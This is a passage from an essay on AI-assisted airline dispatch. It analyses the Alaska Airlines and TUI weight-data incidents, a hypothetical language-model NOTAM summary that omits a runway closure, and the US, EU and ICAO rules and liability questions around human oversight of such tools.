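| Reporting | Reports describe the fault and go to whoever maintains the tool | Reports also describe how person and tool misled each other |
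| Design | The screen shows the original data, so that a fault is visible | The tool also shows what it has checked and what it has left to the dispatcher |
| Main danger | The airline gets used to the fault, as it does to bad weather | The dispatcher gets the blame for the software's mistake |

For dispatch, "threat" is the better default, as long as the airline takes responsibility for fixing it. Merritt and Klinect separate environmental threats, such as storms, from those that originate within the airline's operation. Khoshkhoo classes mistakes by an outside flight-planning supplier as environmental. That seems wrong for a tool the airline chose, can test and can switch off.

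The dispatcher's response then needs its own label. Accepting a bad route should count as an error only if the dispatcher had access to evidence against it and enough time to check. If a summary omits a closure and the airline has removed the original notices from the screen, the record should show a threat and a missing countermeasure, but no dispatcher error.

### Alaska Airlines, January 2023

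On 26 January 2023, two Alaska Airlines Boeing 737s bound for Hawaii scraped their tails on the runway while taking off from Seattle six minutes apart. Both turned back and landed safely. AviationPros' *After Alaska Airlines Planes Bump Runway, a Scramble to ‘Pull the Plug'*, a Seattle Times report from that February, traces the cause to DynamicSource, a program that sends crews the weight and balance figures they need to set thrust and take-off speeds.

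A bug in an update made the weight figures far too low. One Alaska captain said they were off by 20,000 to 30,000 pounds, for aircraft weighing 150,000 to 170,000 pounds. The false weight was the threat, and the two crews' error was to accept it. The undesired state was a take-off with too little thrust and speed, in which the pilots raised the nose too early.

The crews had a countermeasure in which the first officer reads each figure aloud and the captain confirms it. That procedure is good at catching copying errors, but here the number was wrong before it reached the cockpit. After the tail strikes, Alaska told its pilots to pause and ask whether the data made sense.

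Several crews had already done so and alerted dispatch. After the second tail strike, Bret Peyton, the director of operations on duty, stopped every Alaska departure. Staff switched off the automatic transmission, had crews request their figures manually and checked the calculation. Flights resumed after 22 minutes, but the permanent repair took about five hours. Without a manual method, Alaska would have had to choose between a much longer stoppage and flying with figures it could not trust.

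Of the 727 flights Alaska operated that day, 30 took off with wrong data. The airline and the pilots' union separately analysed the two tail strikes and concluded that both aircraft had taken off well within safety limits. Lengthy testing had missed the bug because it appeared only when many aircraft used the system at once.

### TUI, July 2020

On 21 July 2020, a TUI Boeing 737 with 187 passengers left Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca weighing 1,244 kg more than its load sheet stated. According to *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), an upgraded reservation system had counted 38 women as children because their title was "Miss". In the country where the programmers worked, "Miss" meant a child and "Ms" an adult. The system therefore gave each woman a standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg. The AAIB does not explain why these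 figures give a total error of 1,292 kg rather than 1,244 kg.

The threat was the load sheet, which gave a take-off weight 1,606 kg below the flight plan and listed 65 children instead of 29. The pilots noticed the change. The captain thought the number of children was high but plausible, because passengers had often cancelled or altered trips at short notice before the airline's pandemic shutdown. The pilots discussed it and accepted the load sheet, which may have been an error.

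The undesired state was a take-off based on the wrong weight, with speeds one knot too low. The thrust was still sufficient because the crew, as an unrelated precaution, had allowed for a five-knot tailwind in nearly calm air and therefore set 88.3%. The true weight required 88.2% in calm air, but would have required 88.9% with that tailwind.

The airline had known about the fault for 11 days. On 10 July, on the first flight after the upgrade, a flight dispatcher and a systems manager spotted a woman listed as a child, and a check found two more. (In Britain, "dispatcher" can also mean the person who coordinates an aircraft's turnaround at the gate, and the AAIB does not specify which role this person held.) Staff began changing "Miss" to "Ms" by hand for each day's flights, but nobody filed a safety report.

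On 17 July the programmers added an automatic correction, but it worked only for passengers who had not yet checked in. The teams making corrections by hand did not work that weekend, and online check-in for Tuesday's flight opened early on Monday. A programmer was also modifying the automatic correction that Monday, and this may have stopped it from working. On Tuesday three aircraft left with wrong load sheets.

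The AAIB does not say who discovered this or mention any halt to departures. To protect later flights, the airline introduced daily manual checks, a second check against booked passenger loads and, from 24 July, a formal procedure.

### What carries over to AI

Neither program was AI, and engineers could find and repair the fault in each. A language model that omits a notice, however, may include it when someone runs the same request again, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. An interim fix is therefore likely to stay in place longer, and TUI's interim fix failed on its first weekend.

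The human side of these incidents applies better to AI-assisted dispatch. In both cases, crews received the wrong number in its usual place and format, shortly before departure. Alaska's weights were wrong by roughly 12% to 20%, and several crews thought they looked odd. TUI's was wrong by about 2%, and the crew noticed the discrepancy but found an innocent explanation. Dispatchers can explain away an odd route just as easily, since forecasts and military airspace change all day.

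The AAIB notes that TUI's manual called for a new load sheet if the weight changed by more than 500 kg, but the crew had no reason to apply that limit while they believed the load sheet. A better rule would require a recount whenever the plan and the load sheet differ by more than a set amount, even if the difference has a plausible explanation.

### AI as a countermeasure

A tool can also catch people's slips. Merritt and Klinect call equipment such as collision warnings "hard" safeguards and call procedures and training "soft" ones. Software that checks a dispatcher's plan would be a hard safeguard.

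For TUI and Alaska, a short program without AI could have compared 65 children with 29, or the final take-off weight with the planned one, and prompted a recount. An airline can test such a program completely and understand every alarm it raises. AI is more useful where the evidence is in ordinary language, such as a captain's message that an anti-icing system has failed on a flight the dispatcher has just routed through icing.

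Khoshkhoo's audit at Iran Air suggests where dispatchers need help. Observers recorded 152 errors in 36 shifts. By his percentages, about 28 were lapses in radio communication, 24 were lapses in monitoring flights, 20 were missing handover briefings and 12 were insufficient analysis of NOTAMs. Software could point out a flight nobody has looked at for half an hour, or draft a handover from the items still open. Mistakes in these alerts or drafts would do limited harm as long as dispatchers keep checking flights and briefing each other themselves.

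False alarms limit how much a checker can catch. Suppose one load sheet in 1,000 is wrong, and a checker flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Over 1,000 flights, it raises about 101 alarms, and only about one is real. Dispatchers would soon start dismissing them. If the checker flags only 0.1% of correct load sheets, nearly half its alarms are real.

A checker that read only TUI's load sheet would have approved it, because the arithmetic was correct. The booking records could have exposed the fault, but only if they included something besides each passenger's title, such as a date of birth.

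### A briefing that omits a closed runway

In a hypothetical example, a flight is due at 8:00 p.m. at an airport with two runways. The longer runway has equipment that lets aircraft land with cloud as low as 200 feet, but it closes for repairs at 7:00. The approach to the shorter one requires a cloud base of about 600 feet. Because the forecast is for cloud at 2,500 feet and good visibility, US rules let the flight leave without an alternate airport, and the dispatcher plans no fuel for one. A language model has condensed 100 NOTAMs into a one-page briefing and left out the closure.

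| Stage | Chance to catch the omission | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces the briefing | A simple program finds a runway notice that the briefing does not mention | The dispatcher corrects the briefing at almost no cost |
| Planning | The dispatcher reads the original runway notices | The dispatcher adds an alternate and fuel |
| Release | The captain reads the originals | The dispatcher revises the release, perhaps with a short delay |
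| Shift change, with the flight in the air | The incoming dispatcher checks the runways at each destination | The crew slows down to save fuel or plans a fuel stop |
| Cruise | The dispatcher sees the forecast worsen and looks again at the runways | The crew diverts early, while several airports are in reach |
| Half an hour before landing | The crew gets the airport's recorded information, which names the runway in use | The crew chooses quickly between fewer airports |
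| Approach | The controller assigns the short runway | The crew diverts on reserve fuel |

The missing line is the threat. If the airline's procedures require dispatchers to read the original runway notices, releasing the flight without reading them is an error. The undesired state begins with the release, but nobody can see it while the weather stays good.

Now suppose the cloud drops to 400 feet, which would have allowed a landing on the long runway but rules out the short one. The nearest suitable airport is 35 minutes away, and the aircraft has only its 45-minute reserve. At 90 pounds a minute, the diversion burns 3,150 of the remaining 4,050 pounds and leaves enough fuel for ten minutes. A dispatcher who had known of the closure would probably have planned that airport as an alternate, and the aircraft would have arrived there with its full reserve. Merritt and Klinect advise crews in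 an undesired state to recover first and look for causes later. In this case, the crew would divert at once and leave people on the ground to investigate the briefing.

Three of the stages in the table depend on the dispatcher, the captain and the incoming dispatcher reading something besides the briefing. If each reads the original notices and has an independent 60% chance of spotting the closure, about 6% of such omissions get past all three, compared with 100% if they all rely on the briefing.

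People leave out closures too. A sample observation form reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation describes a captain's briefing that did not mention that the last 2,000 feet of the departure runway were closed. At Iran Air, Khoshkhoo's observers recorded insufficient NOTAM analysis in eight of 36 shifts. A model that occasionally omits a notice might still do better than a hurried dispatcher who has a hundred to read.

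### Watching dispatchers at work

The cockpit observations behind TEM grew into the line operations safety audit (LOSA), in which trained observers, mostly working or retired pilots, watch ordinary flights and record threats, errors and responses. Under the rules set out by the Flight Safety Foundation, management and the pilots' representatives sponsor the audit together, and any crew may refuse to take part. Observers do not record names, flight numbers or dates, and the airline may not use the results for discipline. Afterwards, a panel checks each recorded error against the airline's procedures.

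Several airlines have audited dispatch this way. Continental had completed the first phase of its audit by January 2005, using three dispatchers as observers, but Khoshkhoo notes that the airline did not publish detailed results. Iran Air followed in 2015. The LOSA Collaborative, a company that grew out of the Texas research, completed its first dispatch audit in 2019 at American Airlines, which has run a continuous audit since 2021. None of these accounts mentions AI tools.

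Khoshkhoo gives the most detail. Iran Air had 28 dispatchers, and its observers watched 36 shifts of 10 to 12 hours. They recorded 80 threats, 95% of which came from within the airline, mainly poor workspaces and operational pressure. About 22% of the dispatchers' errors led to another error or an undesired state, close to the 25% that Merritt and Klinect report for pilots. The study covers one small office before AI, but it shows that the method can work in a dispatch office.

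To cover AI, observers could record what the tool proposed, whether the original data contradicted it, whether the dispatcher looked at that data and what happened next. They would also see things that a software log leaves out. For example, a log might show that a dispatcher accepted a route after four seconds, but not that two telephones were ringing at the time. *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) makes the same point about recorded flight data, which reliably show what happened but not why.

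However, an observer sitting beside a dispatcher will not notice a closure that the briefing omits. Somebody would have to compare the tool's output with the original notices after the shift. This conflicts with anonymity, because engineers need the flight and time to reproduce a fault, and those details could identify the dispatcher. The airline could send the engineers the tool's inputs and output in a separate fault report that omits how the dispatcher responded.

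Audits are also too small to measure rare faults. At 20 flights a shift, 36 shifts cover 720 flights. If a tool makes one serious mistake in 1,000 flights, there is a 49% chance that none occurs during the audit.

Voluntary reports cover far more flights. Rosenkrans (2016) writes in *Operational Control* that about 21,000 dispatchers at 47 US airlines had ways to report safety concerns, and their reports highlighted miscommunication, overload and technical failures. But people can report only what they notice, and at TUI the people who noticed the fault did not report it.

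### Labels that depend on the outcome

Critics can fairly object that investigators call a decision an error after they know how it turned out. Thirty Alaska flights took off with wrong data, and two scraped their tails. If accepting the weight was an error, the other 28 crews made the same error, but nobody would have examined their flights without the tail strikes. Likewise, the TUI captain's explanation would have been correct if families had changed their bookings.

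Routine observation reduces hindsight bias, because observers write down what they see before anyone knows the outcome, and about three-quarters of the pilot errors they recorded had no further consequence. After an incident, an airline could give a few dispatchers the record with the ending removed and ask what they would have done. If most would have accepted the load sheet, retraining the captain will not prevent a repeat.

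A related complaint is that safety programmes mostly record failures. In 2022 American Airlines created a team of pilots to study what goes well and why, because its other programmes, including LOSA, focus on what needs improving. LOSA also records effective responses, as the FAA points out. The Alaska crews who questioned their weights deserve as much study as the two crews that did not. An airline could ask them which figure looked wrong and what they compared it with, then put that comparison on everyone's screen.

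### One fault, many flights

A more serious limitation is that TEM follows one crew or dispatcher through one flight or shift. Taken by itself, TUI's flight of 10 July was a success, because somebody noticed the threat, staff corrected it and no harm followed. But the same fault remained in the bookings for every later flight. Alaska's single fault would likewise produce 30 separate records, one for each flight, most of them marked as having no consequence.

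Many crews also have a chance to notice a shared fault, but that helps only if their reports reach the same desk quickly. If ten crews each tell a different dispatcher, and each dispatcher corrects one flight, the office may take much longer to recognise the pattern.

For software, then, an airline has to add several steps to TEM:

- Whoever finds a fault asks at once which other flights used the same output, including those already in the air.
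- One person on each shift receives every report of an odd result and can have the function switched off.
- The airline decides beforehand how many matching reports will trigger that, for example two within an hour.
- Somebody tests each interim fix against weekends, night shifts and flights that the system has already processed.
- The fault stays open, with a named owner, until a permanent repair has passed its tests.

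The last two steps address what went wrong at TUI. Alaska completed most of the other steps within 22 minutes, helped by a manager who had the authority to stop the whole network.

Software could do some of this monitoring. In *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System*, Prinzel, Krois and colleagues describe a NASA concept that would combine data from across the airspace and warn people of a developing hazard in time to act. The concept is for future aviation, and they caution that it may place new burdens on the people involved. A modest version for dispatch could compare planned and final weights across all of an airline's flights. Thirty aircraft that each became 20,000 pounds lighter in one morning would stand out, even if every crew had an explanation for its own. Omitting a NOTAM would not change the weights, so the monitor would have to compare every briefing with the original notices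 to find an omission.

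## What do present rules require, and who answers for the decision?

No American, European or international rule specifically requires an airline to show that its dispatchers can override an AI planning tool. An airline that adds such a tool still has general duties to assess the risk, employ enough dispatchers and keep control of its flights. If a flight goes wrong, the dispatcher and captain who signed the release can lose their certificates, while the airline pays most of the compensation. The company that built the tool is the hardest to hold responsible.

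### American rules

The FAA does not certify flight-planning software under Part 121 of Title 14, which governs US airlines, but it does approve parts of the system around that software. Under Sections 121.97 and 121.101, an airline needs approved ways of getting airport data and reports of dangerous weather. Its operations specifications, the document that sets the terms on which it may fly, also cover how it exercises operational control. A tool that ranks routes using weather data from an approved source may therefore need no new approval, but one that replaces approved storm forecasts with its own probably would.

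Section 121.395 requires enough qualified dispatchers at each centre "to ensure proper operational control of each flight", but it sets no number. Suppose an airline raises the load from 20 flights per dispatcher to 60 because a tool now does most of the planning. Each dispatcher would then have ten minutes per flight in a ten-hour shift, but an inspector who objected would have to show that control had become inadequate. Tests of how many faulty plans dispatchers catch at that workload would be good evidence of whether it had.

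Part 5, the most useful American rule for AI in dispatch, does not mention AI. It has required airlines to run a safety management system since 2018. When an airline introduces or changes a system, it must look for hazards, decide whether the risk is acceptable and then monitor whether its safeguards work. If it lists "the dispatcher reviews every route" as a safeguard, it has to find out whether those reviews work. Part 5 leaves the method to the airline, though, and risk assessments are normally private. A 2024 revision also requires an airline to report a hazard to any outside company that could help fix it, which would include a vendor whose summaries leave out runway closures.

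The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) is a nonbinding plan. It favours starting with low-risk uses, treating AI as a tool and holding people responsible. It also separates "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. An airline can test learned AI once per version, but tests of learning AI go out of date as the system changes. No later FAA rule or policy written for AI in dispatch has been found.

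### Is a person in the loop enough?

Phillip Buckendorf, whose company makes Flyways, says the FAA has nothing more to oversee if a person is in the loop of an existing process. Kwon, who interviewed him, quotes nobody from the FAA on this.

The claim may well be right about approval. Dispatchers have always used uncertified aids. Pasha Saleh of Alaska Airlines described colleagues with the Weather Channel and CNN open in browser tabs, and it would be absurd for the FAA to approve each source.

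But Buckendorf's argument holds only if dispatchers judge a route as well with a suggestion on the screen as without one. A weather page gives them evidence, while Flyways also suggests a route. Some pilots in the Flight Planning Testbed accepted a poor route, which is a good reason to test whether dispatchers' judgment holds up, even though the numbers were small. Without such a test, the safety case rests entirely on the dispatcher's judgment, and nobody knows how reliable that is.

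The existing process may also change even if it still ends with the same sign-off. Dispatchers may take on more flights, start from the tool's plan instead of their own, or lose practice at planning by hand. Part 5 requires an airline to assess such changes, and FAA inspectors can ask to see the assessment. It is therefore defensible to say that the tool needs no additional approval, but not that it needs no additional oversight.

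The evidence an airline must provide could sensibly depend on how the software affects the dispatcher's view of the flight. Airlines could introduce software without special evidence if it only displays approved data. If it proposes a finished plan or sets the order in which the dispatcher reads notices, the airline should have to show how often its dispatchers catch the software's mistakes.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

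The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes nearly the opposite approach to Buckendorf's. For systems it classes as high-risk, a person's presence is where the developer's duties begin. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

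- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

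Article 14 is the closest thing in existing law to what IFALDA wants. It goes further in one respect, because it covers the dispatcher's understanding of the output, which IFALDA's override clause does not mention. But Article 14 does not mention time, so a dispatcher with 300 flights could have all five abilities and no chance to use them on most flights. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not "effective", though the article does not specify how often people must catch a mistake.

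### Does it apply to a dispatch tool?

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules probably do not apply directly to an airline's flight-planning tool. An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and its entry on infrastructure covers road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not air traffic or airline planning. Annex I lists product-safety laws. Its entry for the EU's main aviation regulation concerns the design, production and sale of aircraft, with wording about unmanned aircraft and the equipment that controls them, so it does not cover a planning tool in an airline's office.

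Most of the Act does not apply even to the aviation products it lists. These products are in Section B of Annex I, so Article 14 does not bind them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules.

The Act originally applied that duty to the Commission's rules on aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended it to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. One of them, Article 31, empowers the Commission to write rules for air operations, which include flight planning and operational control. The change gives the requirements behind Article 14 a legal path into airline rules for the first time, so for dispatch it is more than the technical correction described by the EU and by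 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an explanatory page on the changes.

The Commission's duty covers only AI that is a "safety component", a term the same amendment redefined. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

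A route recommender and a tool that summarises NOTAMs could both reasonably count as safety components under the second test. A vendor could describe the recommender as performance optimisation because its purpose is to save fuel, but a bad route could take an aircraft into a severe storm. The NOTAM summary is user assistance, but omitting a closure can leave a flight without a usable runway. It is less clear that office software is a "component" of anything, and the amendment does not resolve this for dispatch.

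The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The wording of Article 14 did not change. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but it has no deadline for a rule on dispatch and could adapt the requirements heavily.

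Article 14 could still apply in a dispatch office, because Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates employees. If an airline used such a system to score dispatchers by how often they refused a route, the scoring system could be high-risk from December 2027, even though the tool that proposed the routes would not be.

One duty in the Act now applies to ordinary dispatch tools. Airlines must take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who use AI, taking account of their training and the setting where they use it. The July amendment weakened this duty, so airlines no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A short course might satisfy it, but that is well below IFALDA's request that dispatchers be proficient in the tools' limits and failures.

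European airlines have general duties much like the American ones. Under Regulation (EU) 965/2012, they must manage the risks of their operation, including hazards from products and services they buy. An airline therefore cannot leave the safety of a planning tool to the supplier.

### No ICAO Standard yet

ICAO has published no Standard on AI in flight operations. Its general Standards on operational control and safety management apply whatever software an airline uses, but none sets a test for an AI tool or an override.

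A new rule does not seem close either. ICAO's *Review Outcomes of 42nd Session of the Assembly* (2026), written nine months after the meeting, repeats the Assembly's caution about setting rules early and reports no new rule. ICAO's *Air Navigation Work Programme* lists planned changes to the annexes. The changes to personnel licensing planned for 2026 cover private pilots' medical standards, new types of aircraft and extra crew on helicopters, but not dispatchers or AI.

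Some governments want ICAO to begin with guidance. *Pathways for AI integration in ATM*, from CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, reports that Singapore and Thailand asked for a study of current uses of AI and for guidance on safety-critical ones. A proposal to the Assembly, published by ICAO, suggests a circular or a manual. Neither would be binding, but either could describe a good override test years before states agreed on a Standard.

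The ICAO Assembly asked states to encourage airlines to cover the risks of human-machine interaction in their safety management systems, but the request appears in a passage on digital flight decks (ICAO, *Report of the Technical Commission on Agenda Item 24*, 2025). An airline could sensibly apply it to dispatch but is not obliged to.

### After a bad release

Suppose an AI summary omits a runway closure, an American dispatcher releases the flight without enough fuel, and an emergency landing injures several passengers. US rules treat the four parties quite differently:

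| Party | Main duties | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Give the captain all available information on airport conditions that may affect safety | Retraining, discipline by the airline, or suspension or loss of the dispatcher certificate |
| Captain | Know all available information about the flight | Retraining, discipline, or suspension or loss of the pilot certificate |
| Airline | Keep operational control, employ enough dispatchers and manage risk | Fines, new conditions on its operations, and claims from passengers |
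| Vendor | Mainly its contract with the airline | Claims from the airline, or lawsuits over a defective product |

The dispatcher's duty under Section 121.601 has no exception for information that software left out. The closure was available in the original notices, so the dispatcher has probably broken the rule even if the summary looked complete. But the FAA has discretion, and since 2015 it has generally dealt with honest mistakes through training and better procedures and reserved punishment for reckless or deliberate conduct. A dispatcher who loses a certificate can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA.

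In Europe, legal responsibility for the flight falls mainly on the captain and the airline. An unlicensed planner on the ground can be fired but has no certificate to revoke. The captain may have to answer for an omission in a tool that he or she has never used.

On most international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable for passengers' injuries from an accident on board, so passengers do not need to work out who made the mistake. The airline cannot avoid liability for the first 151,880 special drawing rights per passenger (a little over $200,000) by proving it was careful. Above that amount, it can avoid liability by showing that the harm did not come from its own or its staff's negligence, or that somebody else's fault was the only cause. If a passenger's loss were $500,000, the airline could contest roughly $300,000 on those grounds, but its case would be weak if it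 had never checked whether dispatchers notice omissions.

The airline may then try to recover money from the vendor. How much it gets depends largely on their contract, and software contracts often cap the vendor's liability. Injured passengers can also sue the vendor directly.

American courts have decided similar cases about paper charts. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), which followed an airliner crash near Las Vegas, a federal appeals court treated an approach chart as a product and its misleading scale as a defect. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld Jeppesen's liability for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure. A vendor whose tool repeats a bad forecast might face the same argument. But courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and a language model may summarise the same notices differently each time, whereas every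 pilot who buys a chart gets the same one.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes European law clearer by treating software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. These rules should help injured passengers, but they do not protect the dispatcher's job or the captain's licence.

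### The moral crumple zone

The dispatcher may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who can end up taking the blame when an automated system fails despite having little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it at the person's expense. Her examples include Air France 447, one of the disasters IFALDA cites, in which public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had shaped their situation.

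A dispatcher with hundreds of flights fits her description closely. The dispatcher signs the release, but the airline set the workload and the vendor chose what the summary left out. The signature is also the easiest evidence for an investigator to find.

Something similar can happen without AI. In November 2016, a charter flight from Bolivia to Colombia ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 71 people. Its flight plan showed that the flight would take four hours and 22 minutes and that the fuel would last exactly as long. An official who reviewed the plan at the departure airport said she had objected but had no power to stop the flight, though her account is disputed. Bolivian prosecutors charged her.

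The reply to Elish is that people pay attention to what they will have to answer for. If the airline and vendor take all the blame, a dispatcher has less reason to open the original notices on a busy night. The captain also needs to know that someone on the ground is accountable for the release.

Experiments give this reply some support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, told some participants in a simulated flying task that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for overall performance or the accuracy of decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Those accountable for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not improve in the same way. A dispatcher whose managers ask only about late departures is in much the same position as the second group.

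The participants were students. In an earlier experiment by the same research group with 25 airline pilots, telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, a new rule making dispatchers accountable may add little, since they already sign every release.

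A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 supports both arguments. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was streaming a television programme on a phone. The driver had neglected a clear duty, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. But the NTSB also found that the company had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about people's known tendency to stop watching automation that usually works, and punishing the driver addressed neither problem.

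Personal responsibility is most useful when the dispatcher can act on it. A dispatcher who has 20 minutes and the original notices but doesn't read them should answer for that. If the dispatcher has only 90 seconds and a summary, the threat of losing a certificate doesn't give them the time they need.

### What would make IFALDA's demand fair?

IFALDA wants clear accountability for safety-critical decisions made with AI, and wants certified people to keep "ultimate responsibility and authority". It asks ICAO to put this in guidance, but to put the human override in binding Standards. If ICAO adopted only the guidance, dispatchers could be held responsible for decisions without a guaranteed way to override the AI.

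Pairing responsibility with authority is right, but "ultimate" is a poor word. Under both Annex 6 and US rules, the airline is responsible for operational control, and it decides how many dispatchers to employ and which tools to buy. Airlines could use the word to shift that responsibility to dispatchers, which a dispatchers' association should not want. It would be clearer to make the dispatcher answerable for the decision on a flight, the airline for the conditions in which the dispatcher makes it, and the vendor for defects and for known weaknesses it fails to disclose.

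The dispatcher's share of responsibility is fair only if the airline provides enough time for the checks its procedures require. The airline could calculate a workload limit from the minutes those checks take. If they take 12 minutes per flight and a dispatcher can spend eight hours of a ten-hour shift on them, the limit is 40 flights. An airline that assigns 60 has decided that dispatchers will skip a third of the checks, and it should answer for the result.

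Dispatchers also need the original data and a record of what was on the screen, both when they decide and afterwards. ECA and IFALPA ask for something similar for pilots and other operators. They want a reliable way to reconstruct what a person was shown at any given time. Without it, a tribunal might judge the dispatcher by a corrected summary that the software produced only after the decision.

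The last condition is **protection for those who report**. Existing law covers much of this:

- In the United States, dispatchers can report to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA does not use those reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Many airlines also have a programme in which the company, the FAA and usually the union review reports together. A federal law known as AIR21 forbids airlines to punish employees for reporting safety violations.
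- In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 protects people who report an occurrence from punishment by their employer, unless they acted wilfully or with serious disregard for an obvious risk. Its list of people who must report includes crews and those who prepare load sheets, but does not name flight dispatchers. They can report voluntarily with the same protection from their employer.

These protections are strongest for a dispatcher who notices a mistake before it causes harm. They do less for one who learns of an omission only after an accident, because that dispatcher could not have reported it earlier. They may also do little for a dispatcher whose cautious refusals lead to a poor performance review months later, because it would be hard to prove the refusals were the reason.

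An airline could close part of that gap by promising not to discipline dispatchers for a reasonable refusal, or for missing a fault that its own tests show most of their colleagues would miss. The promise should not cover a dispatcher who signs 40 releases without opening them. The promise would also give the airline a reason to run those tests, because without them it could not tell whether most dispatchers would have missed the same fault.
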